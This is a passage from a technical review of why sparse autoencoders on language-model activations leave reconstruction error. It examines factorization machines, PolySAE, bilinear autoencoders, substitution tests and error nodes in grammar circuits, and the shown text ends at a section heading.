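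Among the 7,500 units, number 4022 differed most across the four kinds of sentence, with F = 26.72 and p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹. (F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them.) Claflin set this unit to various multiples of its normal value, from −4 to 4, and recorded the change in the logits of four sets of words. A logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability. The sets were:

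- formal and neutral, such as "therefore"
- formal and emotional, such as "devastated"
- casual and neutral, such as "yeah"
- casual and emotional, such as "totally"

Formality and emotion interacted in their effect on the changes (F = 5.06, p = 0.027), and the interaction came mainly from the casual, emotional words. Neither of the two controls produced a significant interaction. One changed the weights of the linear part, and the other changed unit 1113, which was active but did not respond to the kind of sentence.

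Choosing one unit out of 7,500 can produce a false positive, but this unit's response to the sentences is too strong to explain that way, since its p-value is only about 0.00002 even after multiplying by 7,500. However, the test probably did not measure interaction. Its F and p values match a comparison of 40 sentences in four groups that tests for any difference between the groups. A unit that responded only to emotion could also pass.

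The result for the words is much more vulnerable to correction for multiple tests. Claflin mentions another responsive unit, number 2020, with weaker interaction effects. If he tried both, correcting for two attempts raises the p-value from 0.027 to 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

He also found significant interactions with the unit at −4, 0 and 4 times its normal value (p = 0.027, 0.026 and 0.040). The effect sizes he lists are 0.0007, 0.0001 and 0.0004, which are roughly proportional to the settings' distances from the normal value of 1 (5, 1 and 3). The three tests therefore seem to measure one pattern at three scales, and are not independent confirmations. If the sizes are in logits, they are tiny, since a change of 0.0007 alters the odds of a word by less than 0.1%.

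A more basic problem is that this test compares categories of output words, whereas the second difference requires switching emotion and formality on and off in the model's input. Adding any fixed vector to the activation changes the logits of the four sets by different amounts, which are rarely additive. For example, a vector that promotes words such as "totally" might raise the casual, emotional set by 1 and leave the other three unchanged. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although no layer has combined emotion with formality. An ordinary latent for casual emphasis would give the same result. The proportional effects also fit this explanation, because scaling a fixed vector up and down would produce them.

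The controls do not rule this out. Claflin selected unit 4022 because it responded to the sentences and unit 1113 because it did not, so it is unsurprising that their effects on related words differ. He also did not choose the linear weights as the strongest of thousands of candidates. A fairer control would be the most responsive of 7,500 units from an autoencoder trained on vectors that contain no products.

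These units are also hard to interpret, and Claflin describes them as largely opaque to direct inspection. They activated most strongly on words such as "that" and punctuation such as a closing bracket, but he suggests that integration features may not represent what activates them most strongly in natural text. He also reports that the small model behaved unreliably even with an ordinary autoencoder, and he leaves tests on other models and layers to future work.

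The four kinds of sentence could still support a better test, which would measure the original autoencoder's error instead of unit 4022. The factorization machine multiplies latents by design, so its units will usually respond to combinations whether or not the language model does. The original autoencoder's error has no such products built in. Comparing its average over the emotional, casual sentences with its averages over the other three kinds would give a second difference for the error. The sentences would have to match in everything except tone, and the encoder's nonlinearity could still produce part of the result.

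## Do autoencoders with interaction terms in the decoder leave less error?

If products of latents explain much of the error, an autoencoder whose decoder includes such products should leave less error than a plain one. Claflin tested this with a joint model, but against a weak baseline. Koromilas and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of autoencoder the same width, number of active latents and training data. Their autoencoder with products, PolySAE, left slightly more error than the plain one in most cases, although its individual latents matched labelled properties of text better.

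### How the polynomial decoder works

PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds two terms to the decoder:

x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

Here y₁ is the usual weighted sum of directions, y₂ contains products of two latents, and y₃ contains products of three. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives a plain autoencoder.

With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own vector. PolySAE therefore first adds the latents together in various mixtures:

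mᵣ = z₁u₁ᵣ + z₂u₂ᵣ + … + zₙuₙᵣ

It then takes powers of these mixtures:

y₁ = Σᵣ mᵣpᵣ,  y₂ = Σᵣ mᵣ²qᵣ,  y₃ = Σᵣ mᵣ³tᵣ

where pᵣ, qᵣ and tᵣ are learned vectors as long as the activation. The linear term uses as many mixtures as the activation has entries, 768 in GPT-2 small. The other two terms reuse only the first 64 of them, or 128 in the larger models. The weights of different mixtures are perpendicular to each other. For GPT-2 small, all this adds only about 3 percent to the number of parameters.

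Squaring a mixture multiplies every pair of latents in it, but also each latent by itself:

(z₁u₁ + z₂u₂)² = z₁²u₁² + z₂²u₂² + 2z₁z₂u₁u₂

PolySAE keeps the squares of single latents, which a correct factorization machine subtracts. Even a large drop in error would therefore not prove interaction, because the squares could account for it.

### Star, coffee and Starbucks

The main example from Koromilas and colleagues is the word "Starbucks" in a text about beer with espresso, where a latent for "star" and a latent for "coffee" are both active. The arithmetic below is an illustration of how the decoder could handle it. Let z₁ and z₂ be the strengths of the two latents, d₁ and d₂ their directions, and e₃ an extra direction that the model uses for the company. Two mixtures are enough to isolate the product:

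m₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  m₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

½m₁² − ½m₂² = z₁z₂

With q₁ = ½e₃, q₂ = −½e₃ and λ₂ = 1, the reconstruction is

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂e₃

In a text about astronomy, z₂ is zero, the two squares cancel, and only the star direction remains. When both latents have strength 1, the decoder adds e₃. A plain decoder with the same two latents can produce only d₁ + d₂ and would need a third latent to add e₃.

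The product alone still doesn't distinguish the compound from a co-occurrence of its parts. If both latents were active on a token in a review of the coffee at a five-star hotel, the decoder would add e₃ there too, because it receives only the latents. It could tell the two cases apart only if the strengths of the two latents or the other active latents differed.

Isolating one pair this way takes two mixtures, so 64 mixtures can isolate at most 32 pairs. Any further pairs must share mixtures, which adds products of unrelated latents.

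### The error at equal width and sparsity

Koromilas and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on the residual stream at one layer of each of four language models. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents with 64 active, and was trained on 300 million tokens for GPT-2 small and 500 million for the other models. They repeated the comparison with three sparsity rules, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

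The table gives the mean squared error on held-out text, with the plain autoencoder first and PolySAE second.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

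PolySAE's error was lower in three of the twelve configurations, equal in two and higher in seven. Koromilas and colleagues call the errors comparable, which is reasonable because the differences are at most about 6 percent where the figures have enough digits to calculate them. They give one figure per configuration, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The errors can't be compared between models because they are not divided by the variance of the activations. Loss recovery, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, never differed by more than 0.003.

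### Why a more general decoder can leave more error

PolySAE can reproduce any plain decoder exactly, because its linear term has a full set of mixtures and λ₂ and λ₃ can be zero. Its lowest possible error is no higher than the plain autoencoder's. Where the measured error was higher, training probably didn't find the best solution. Overfitting is unlikely with so few extra parameters and so much text.

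A comparison of designs on GPT-2 small also suggests that training affects the error. The plain TopK autoencoder had an error of 0.52 and scored 67.1 on the classification test described below.

| Polynomial decoder | Error | Classification score |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0.58 | 76.0 |
| With few mixtures for the products | 0.53 | 75.0 |
| With perpendicular weights as well (PolySAE) | 0.55 | 77.9 |

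When Koromilas and colleagues restricted the decoder's rank, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.53, even though a restriction can't lower the best error a decoder could reach. Requiring perpendicular weights then raised the error again but improved classification, so the published design is not the one that reconstructs best.

The PolySAE paper also found that using more than 64 mixtures for the products did not reduce the error, and concluded that the extra capacity was unnecessary. But training may have made poor use of the larger decoder, so this result doesn't rule out further interactions. With 64 mixtures, there are about a million weights for 134 million pairs, so PolySAE, like Claflin's machine, could not represent a large number of unrelated pairs.

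The results are still evidence against the idea that a simple rule for combining latents explains a large share of the error. If it explained half, for example, the effect would probably have shown up despite imperfect training. Claflin's products also added very little once his linear part was present. Smaller effects remain possible, as do interactions that don't follow a shared rule.

Another possibility is that the plain autoencoder has already learned the common compounds as separate latents, leaving little for products to add. All three reductions in error were in Matryoshka autoencoders, whose smallest dictionaries have few latents available for compounds. This fits the explanation, but four Matryoshka comparisons are too few to establish it.

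### What the products did change

Koromilas and colleagues tested the latents on six classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article or the language of a piece of code. For each task, they picked the latent whose average strength differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on it alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which falls with both false alarms and misses. PolySAE's average F1 over the twelve configurations was 8.3 percentage points higher. The gain was 11.7 points for GPT-2 small but only 3.3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models.

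Part of PolySAE's advantage disappears when the classifier can use five latents. Adding the improvements reported for five latents to the original scores reduces its average lead to about 5.5 points and puts the plain autoencoder 7 points ahead for Gemma with TopK. PolySAE does more to concentrate information in single latents than to add information.

The classifiers don't take the products as input, so any benefit from the products must come through training. Plausibly, the products capture some of the variation with context, which lets a latent keep a more general meaning. However, requiring perpendicular weights added 2.9 points in GPT-2 small, so the products can't explain the whole gain. The comparison lacks a control autoencoder with the same mixtures and perpendicular weights but with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero.

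Koromilas and colleagues calculated an interaction strength for each pair of latents from PolySAE's decoder weights. These strengths had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents occurred together, while the covariance of latents in a plain autoencoder had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. This contrast is of limited value because covariance is largely a measure of co-occurrence, and random decoder weights would also give a correlation near zero. The 0.06 correlation does rule out that the products merely copy the most frequent pairs.

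They then tested whether the pairs were meaningful. The 10,000 most active latents form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had more than a negligible interaction strength. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, scored 70,000 of these on how well example texts matched the concept that the two latents would jointly imply. It gave 8,550 of them, or 12 percent, a score above 0.9. But both latents were active in all the example texts, and such texts will often be about both subjects even if the two latents don't interact in the decoder. Scores for pairs with negligible interaction strength would have shown what percentage to expect without interaction.

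The last test was steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. For each of 27 compounds, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of the two component latents to the residual stream of GPT-2 small and checked how highly the model ranked the target word on 12 prompts. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas the plain autoencoder's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". Compared with no steering, PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3. They did better than the plain autoencoder's directions on 21 of the 27 compounds.

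These experiments added only dᵢ + dⱼ, without the products, so they are evidence that PolySAE's ordinary directions are more useful for steering towards these compounds. The 27 compounds also came from examples of PolySAE's own interactions. A plain autoencoder might do better with a single latent for the compound, if it has one.

PolySAE's interactions could be real and still have almost no effect on the error, because a pair's contribution to the mean squared error depends on how often both latents are active as well as on the strength of their interaction. If the product of two latents adds a vector of typical feature length on one token in a million, it contributes a millionth of that vector's squared length to the average. Koromilas and colleagues single out pairs with strong interactions but low co-occurrence as especially meaningful.

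### Products of activation coordinates

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use products in a different way. Each latent multiplies two readings of the activation:

z = (l·x)(r·x)

where l and r are learned directions. The autoencoder reconstructs a table of all the products xᵢxⱼ of the activation's entries, written xxᵀ, instead of x itself. PolySAE multiplies latents, whereas a bilinear autoencoder multiplies the activation's coordinates.

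Products in this table are not evidence that the model combined features. For the activation a e₁ + b e₂, where a and b are independent features, the table contains a², b² and ab, so the autoencoder needs to reconstruct ab even though no layer computed it. The table is also the same for x and −x, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the activation's sign.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of bilinear latent on every other layer of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, with 8,192 latents each. An atomic latent is the square of one reading. A composite latent is a weighted sum of squares, about 16 on average, and a quadratic latent can use all 16,384 readings. Quadratic latents left the least error and atomic latents the most. Results were similar for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

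We would expect this order from flexibility alone, because each kind includes the previous one as a special case. Dooms and colleagues interpret the order as a sign that models represent many concepts in several dimensions. For example, a composite latent made of two squares can cover the plane of a circle. Features with several dimensions can leave error in a plain autoencoder even when they don't interact, as the days of the week did earlier.

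Both papers also compare bilinear autoencoders with a plain TopK autoencoder, which requires converting its error. Suppose that the activation has length 1, the plain reconstruction has squared error s, and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction. The squared error of the corresponding table is then

‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = 2s − s²

so an error of 0.20 becomes 0.36. After a conversion of this kind, the bilinear autoencoders reconstruct better at most layers. But this is a comparison on the task that only they were trained for. The plain autoencoder learned to reconstruct x, and the papers do not report how well a bilinear one would do at that.

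The number of active latents also differed. A bilinear autoencoder has a penalty that favours latents with a few large values over many similar ones, but no limit on how many are nonzero for a token. When Dooms and Gauderis tried a TopK rule, they needed more than 500 active latents for competitive reconstruction, compared with 50 in their plain baseline.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that carries information from earlier tokens forward, so its decoder reads more nonzero values than a standard one does. The paper checks whether this is an unfair advantage by keeping only the largest K values that each decoder uses. The new method did not depend on the extra values, but a competing method with a dense code lost much of its reconstruction quality. Bilinear autoencoders would need a similar check before their lower error could count as an advantage at equal sparsity.

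### Less error without any products

Changing the encoder can also reduce the error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) keeps the ordinary linear decoder and replaces the encoder's fixed activation function with a trainable one. The paper claims that, at the same expected L0, the trainable function is never worse than ReLU and, under certain assumptions, reconstructs strictly better than JumpReLU or TopK with a fixed k. Since the decoder still adds separate contributions, any such gain comes from choosing better latents or better strengths for them, not from modelling interactions.

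The trainable function can be added to an already trained autoencoder, and the same approach would help with PolySAE's training problem. If PolySAE started from a trained plain autoencoder with λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero, its initial error would equal the plain autoencoder's. If both then received the same further training, a lower error for PolySAE would be much better evidence that the polynomial terms help, though one would still have to rule out the squares and cubes of single latents as the cause.

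## What happens to the model when the error is removed?

A small error can still matter to the model's output, because squared error weights every direction equally, while the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Researchers therefore also measure the error's effect on the output, using the substitution test that Claflin took from Gurnee. The test replaces an activation with its reconstruction, which removes the error, and runs the remaining layers as usual.

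The usual measure of the change is KL divergence. If p(y) is the original probability of each possible next token y, and q(y) is its probability after the substitution, then

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The rise in cross-entropy loss, the other common measure, does not register a substitution that only reshuffles the probabilities of tokens other than the actual next one.

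Many papers report the share of the loss recovered, on a scale where deleting the activation scores 0 percent and leaving it intact scores 100. This can make the damage look small. If the loss is 3 originally, 13 with the activation deleted and 4 with the reconstruction, the share recovered is 90 percent, even though the loss has risen by a third.

The test is still common. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) inserts a reconstruction into the model, treats the resulting model as a proxy for the original, and proposes a framework for certifying the proxy's faithfulness. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports the KL divergence averaged over a model's layers.

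### More damage than random noise

Gurnee ran the test on GPT-2 small in 2024, using 2 million tokens of text and autoencoders with 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

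Shrinkage did not explain the gap. A few extreme tokens did not explain it either, because the whole distribution of KL values was higher. Errors that build up over a passage were not the main cause, since the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. But the gap varied a lot between reconstructions. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many were about as harmful as a typical random point and many others were far worse.

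Gurnee took this as a sign that autoencoders make systematic errors and may miss important parts of what the model represents. Claflin cites such "pathological behavioral errors" to motivate the idea that autoencoders miss the integration of features.

Some readers of Gurnee's post suggested a simpler reason. A random vector in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction that the later layers use, so it barely affects them, whereas an error made up of a few missing or misestimated features lies along those directions and affects them a lot. Gurnee agreed that this made sense but replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be worse than the random points, which was not the case.

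Such a gap can easily arise. Suppose that the later layers respond to only 100 of the 768 dimensions, and that the KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the change within those 100. Random noise would have about 13 percent of its squared length there. An error of the same length with half of its squared length there would produce 3.8 times the KL divergence, whatever the error consists of.

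### Noise that resembles activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that the type of noise added to an activation strongly affects how much the output changes. They pushed activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small in different directions and recorded how far they could push before the output began to change. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations had much more effect than noise spread evenly over all directions. Pushing an activation towards that of an unrelated text changed the output even sooner. However, such a push also removes part of the original activation, and Heimersheim later wrote that this might largely explain the result.

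Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂, which does not involve x. If activations are sums of features, so is this difference, with some features having negative strengths. They also tried the difference between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. When they repeated Gurnee's test, reconstructions again did far more damage than evenly spread noise. Both new kinds of noise generally came closer to matching the reconstructions' damage, but how close varied considerably by layer. At layer 6, autoencoders across a range of L0 values did about as much damage as the covariance-matched noise. The forum version of their work lists the variation between layers as an open question.

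Engels and colleagues summarise both replies by saying that the excess damage disappears with the new baseline. This overstates Lee and Heimersheim's results, and Heimersheim and Mendel did not test reconstruction errors.

The match at layer 6 still removes much of the reason to read Gurnee's result as a sign of missing computation. The difference between two independent random vectors with the same mean and covariance C has mean zero and covariance 2C, so this noise shares with real activations only the directions in which they vary most. It contains no particular features or interactions, yet it does about as much damage for its length as the autoencoder's error.

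Large errors can also do little damage. Lee and Heimersheim tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These autoencoders generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. In the forum version, they suggest that the training moved the error into directions that activations rarely use.

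### A good score does not identify the features

A small KL divergence after substitution does not guarantee that the dictionary is right, since the dictionary may still lack the directions that training would normally find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stays fixed at random values. The fixed versions did only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points did about as well as fully trained ReLU autoencoders, and sometimes better.

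The average over ordinary text can also hide damage to a particular ability. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a training method meant to preserve what separate decoders can read from an activation. On 2,048 passages of web text, inserting the method's reconstructions into GPT-2 gave a KL divergence about 1 to 3 percent lower than inserting those of ordinary autoencoders. But on 2,048 prompts that require the model to choose the correct one of two names, the method's reconstructions made it 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones did.

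### Putting back one part of the error

Engels and colleagues used this test and found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they inserted the reconstruction plus one of the two parts and measured how much of the lost performance was recovered. They predicted the recovery from the part's average length and, separately, from the share of variance it explained. The linear part may have mattered slightly more than predicted.

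The nonlinear error is therefore not harmless noise. If it were spread evenly over all directions, we would expect it to do much less damage for its size than the linear error, as evenly spread noise did in GPT-2. But the two parts could do similar damage simply because they lie in directions of similar importance to the later layers, so this result doesn't show whether their contents differ.

The same limit applies to interactions. In the earlier example, a conjunction of two features and an unrelated missing feature both add the vector e₃ on 1 percent of tokens. The later layers receive only the activation, with no record of how earlier layers produced it. If they use the third coordinate in the same way in both cases, deleting either one does the same damage on a given token.

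### Error nodes

Reconstruction error is a particular problem for circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computation that is enough to perform one task, such as choosing between "has" and "have". In the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, the nodes are individual latents at particular layers, and each edge represents the effect of one node on another. The latents do not add up to the full activation, so the circuit also needs an error node containing the whole error vector of each reconstruction.

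Anthropic's attribution graphs also have error nodes. The graphs use transcoders, sparse models that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and an error node contains the part of the output that the transcoder misses. As Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues explain in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, these nodes make the replacement model match the original exactly but have no interpretation of their own. They often account for a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

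To find out how much a node matters, one runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and copies the node's value from the second run into the first. The effect is

effect = m(with the copied value) − m(original)

where m is a score for the model's answer, here the logit of the plural verb minus that of the singular verb. Repeating this for every node would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from gradients. Kutsyk and colleagues found that the estimates for residual-stream error nodes correlated almost perfectly with the real effects.

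### Removing error nodes from a grammar circuit

Kutsyk and colleagues carried out their experiments as part of AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They studied how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the next verb should be "go" and not "goes". They used public Gemma Scope autoencoders and measured performance by faithfulness:

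F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's score in favour of the correct verb. m(C) is the score after replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, and m(∅) is the score after doing this to every node. If the full model scores 6, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 0, faithfulness is 0.5.

When the full model's output is uncertain, the denominator of faithfulness is close to zero, so faithfulness can take extreme values. Kutsyk and colleagues therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the model's score was above 4. This reduced the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so the average does not describe its performance on a typical prompt.

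Removing the error nodes in the residual stream, again by replacing them with their averages, did far more damage than removing those of the MLP and attention outputs. Marks and colleagues had found the same. Gurnee points out that replacing the residual stream replaces the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, whereas replacing one layer's output changes only one part of that sum. The greater damage therefore does not show that the residual stream's errors contain more of the model's computation per unit of size.

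The milder damage from removing MLP errors is some evidence, though, that they contain few feature interactions this task needs. If an MLP layer computed a combination the task needed and the autoencoder on its output missed it, removing that layer's error node should hurt performance. The damage could still be small if many layers computed similar combinations or if later layers compensated. Subject-verb agreement may also need few combinations.

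### Restoring 25 latents

Kutsyk and colleagues thought the diagram suggested that the errors contribute to latents in later layers. The attention layer at layer 16 moves information about the subject to the last token. The most important error node, at layer 17, strongly influences a latent for plural subjects at layer 18. The importance of the error nodes drops sharply after layer 18. When they removed the error nodes of four consecutive layers at a time, layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and groups that began at layer 18 or later mattered very little.

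They then removed the last token's residual-stream error nodes at every layer except the last two, and restored the latents with the largest estimated effects to their pre-removal values.

| Latents restored at the last token | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| none | 0.13 |
| the plural-subject latent at layer 18 | no improvement |
| 25 at layer 18 | up to about 0.6 |
| about 25 in layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.85 |
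| 3 chosen from layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

The range for layers 18 and 19 covers several versions of the experiment. Restoring latents in layers 16 and 17 alone had no major effect, so the recovery depended on which important latents were restored.

Much of the damage therefore reaches the output through a small set of latents in layers 18 and 19. The recovery is weaker evidence that the errors are intermediate steps in computing those latents, because restoring a latent for plural subjects directly gives the model information about the answer. This would help no matter how the information had been lost. Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge that a successful restoration could not confirm their hypothesis, because the errors might also affect the output by another route.

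The last two layers behaved differently. When the final error node was also removed, no set of restored latents compensated for it. Kutsyk and colleagues had left the error in the last two layers because their hypothesis did not apply there, so 0.13 and 0.85 come from a model that still had part of its error.

### What the grammar errors might contain

Kutsyk and colleagues favoured an explanation based on cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. The model may build a feature over several layers, each writing part of it, so that the feature is complete only after the last. Suppose that four layers each add 0.25 of a feature's direction to the residual stream, and that the autoencoder at every layer has a latent for the feature with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6. The feature's strength is 0.25 after the first layer and 0.5 after the second, so the latent stays off and the whole contribution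 goes into the error. After the third layer the strength is 0.75, so the latent switches on and the error disappears. This matches the observation that the error nodes lose importance once the plural-subject latents appear.

Anthropic's evidence for the idea came from a crosscoder, a sparse model whose latents each have a separate decoder vector for each of several layers. For many latents, these vectors grew and shrank gradually from layer to layer. Anthropic noted that this pattern could also arise if a single layer produced a feature and the next amplified it. Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train crosscoders to test the idea on the grammar circuit but did not get them to work well enough.

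Cross-layer superposition is compatible with both accounts of the error. The parts that each layer adds could come from combining features, such as "subject" with "plural", or they could just as well be copies of a feature that attention brings in from an earlier token. In the example above, the error would be the same in either case, because it comes from a threshold that is too high for a weak feature.

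Another possibility is that the errors contain ordinary features that the autoencoders never learned. Kutsyk and colleagues found this odd because about 12 autoencoders in a row would have to miss features for a very common grammatical task. They also noticed that the early error nodes mainly influence each other, as if they contained the same features. The objection is not very strong, because a vector that one layer writes into the residual stream normally stays there, and autoencoders of the same design are likely to miss it at every layer for the same reason. Gurnee found that tokens with a large KL gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others.

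Kutsyk and colleagues thought it somewhat more likely that the errors contain redundant features, left over from mechanisms that the model learned early in training and later mostly replaced. Such features could be too weak for an autoencoder to learn but still somewhat useful to the model. However, removing the errors did more damage than the researchers would expect from removing a backup mechanism.

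### Does the damage come from unfamiliar activations?

Removing an error could worsen the model's performance even if the error contained nothing useful, because the reconstruction may be unlike any activation that the later layers normally receive. Those layers might then fail to compute the plural-subject latents, and restoring those latents would repair the damage, as it did in the experiment.

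Some evidence suggests that later layers treat sums of latents differently from real activations. Real activations often sit on plateaus, regions where small changes to the activation have little effect on the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around activations built from latents. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes how, when one input's activation is gradually moved toward another's, the output can change little for most of the way and then change sharply. An error that pushes an activation just past the edge of a plateau could therefore change the output far more than a slightly smaller error would.

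Replacing many layers at once makes the problem worse because each autoencoder after the first receives an activation that earlier substitutions have changed. If each of 24 substitutions preserved 95 percent of the score and these fractions multiplied, 29 percent of the score would remain.

The error nodes have an effect even when nobody removes them, so unfamiliar activations can't be the whole explanation. Copying in the error from a prompt whose subject has the opposite grammatical number shifts the answer towards the other verb form, so the errors carry information about the subject. In the restoration experiment, Kutsyk and colleagues expected that setting the errors to zero instead of to their averages would make the activations less natural and the performance worse, but restoring latents worked better. With 100 latents from layers 16 to 19, faithfulness reached 1.

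Yet the errors could carry this information without containing any missing feature or interaction. If an autoencoder set the strength of its plural-subject latent too low, the error would contain the rest of that feature. Copying that error from a plural prompt to a singular one would favour the plural verb.

Removing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would narrow down the possible explanations. If only the nonlinear part mattered, its main role might be to keep the activation similar to those the later layers normally receive. An effect from removing the linear part would make it more likely that the autoencoder had missed some features or represented them too weakly. But a conjunction with its own direction would also be in the linear part, so this experiment would not separate the two explanations.

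### Looking for combinations in the error

Kutsyk and colleagues also considered whether the error contains "derived" features, meaning Boolean functions of simpler ones. To test this, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, on sentences such as "Alice: The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa". Some probes had to detect whether exactly one of two properties was present, for example that Alice is the speaker and that the statement is true. For two properties a and b this is

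a + b − 2ab

so no linear probe can compute it from a and b alone, and something must already have formed the product ab.

The probes detected these combinations better in the error than in the reconstruction, as the derived-feature hypothesis predicts. But they also detected the simple properties better in the error, so the advantage was not specific to combinations. Accuracy for the combinations was high in the reconstruction too. In further tests on other datasets, fitting the probes better removed the error's apparent advantage over the full activation. Kutsyk and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

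Even a clear advantage for the error would be hard to interpret. The autoencoder's nonlinear encoder can create a product that was absent from the activation but appears in both the reconstruction and the error. Successful probes on the full activation would rule this out, but they would show only that the model had formed the product somewhere, not that the autoencoder had failed to capture it.

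## Can the error be traced to computation in earlier MLP layers?

According to the interaction account, the error originates in feature interactions in earlier MLP layers, but most of the evidence so far comes from the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of all the earlier attention and MLP layers. Neighbouring layers of the stream also share much of their content. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, note that autoencoders trained on nearby layers of the stream learn very similar features, while those trained on nearby MLP layers learn separate sets. Part of an error at layer 20 could therefore have been in the stream since layer 5. To trace it to a particular MLP layer, researchers have to examine that layer's inputs and outputs.

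### Predicting the error from earlier components

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the reconstruction error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the residual stream one layer earlier, an attention output and an MLP output, which together make up the residual stream at layer 20. For each part, they fitted a linear regression from the reconstruction of a public autoencoder (about 16,000 latents, L0 of about 60) to the layer-20 error. These regressions explained 6 to 10 percent of the variance of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the variance of the nonlinear error.

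The paper is not entirely clear about which layers the regressions used. Its formula for the residual stream includes the attention and MLP outputs of layer 20, but its text describes autoencoders from layer 19. If the text is accurate, the regressions left out the last MLP layer before the error.

The layer-20 reconstruction itself explained 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. Write n for the nonlinear error and Mx + m₀ for the linear prediction of the error from the activation x. The reconstruction is then

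x̂ = (x − Mx − m₀) − n

so it contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed. The part in brackets is a linear function of x and therefore uncorrelated with n. A regression from x̂ to n will always find something, whatever the error consists of. The same effect may inflate the figures for the earlier components. If the autoencoder one layer earlier makes similar mistakes on similar activations, its reconstruction contains similar mistakes, and these help to predict the error at layer 20.

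The low percentages are compatible with a large contribution from earlier MLP layers, because the regressions are linear and use reconstructions instead of the actual outputs. In the worked example, a linear map of the stream before the MLP layer explained only 18 percent of the conjunction ab, and for rarer features it explains about 2 percent. Regressions from the earlier stream could therefore explain only 6 to 10 percent of the error even if all of it consisted of conjunctions.

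The MLP output is a better place to look for the conjunction, which has its own direction there that a linear map can recover. But the regression used an autoencoder's reconstruction of that output, which omits whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. If a conjunction is too rare for the layer-20 dictionary to represent, it is probably too rare for an MLP dictionary of the same width, so both reconstructions would omit it.

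A high percentage would also have been ambiguous. Suppose an MLP layer writes an ordinary feature into directions that older features already use. A linear map of the whole activation can't separate the new feature from the older ones, because the activation contains only their sum in those directions, but a linear map of the MLP output alone can recover the new feature. The MLP output would then predict part of the nonlinear error even though the layer had not combined any features.

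### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

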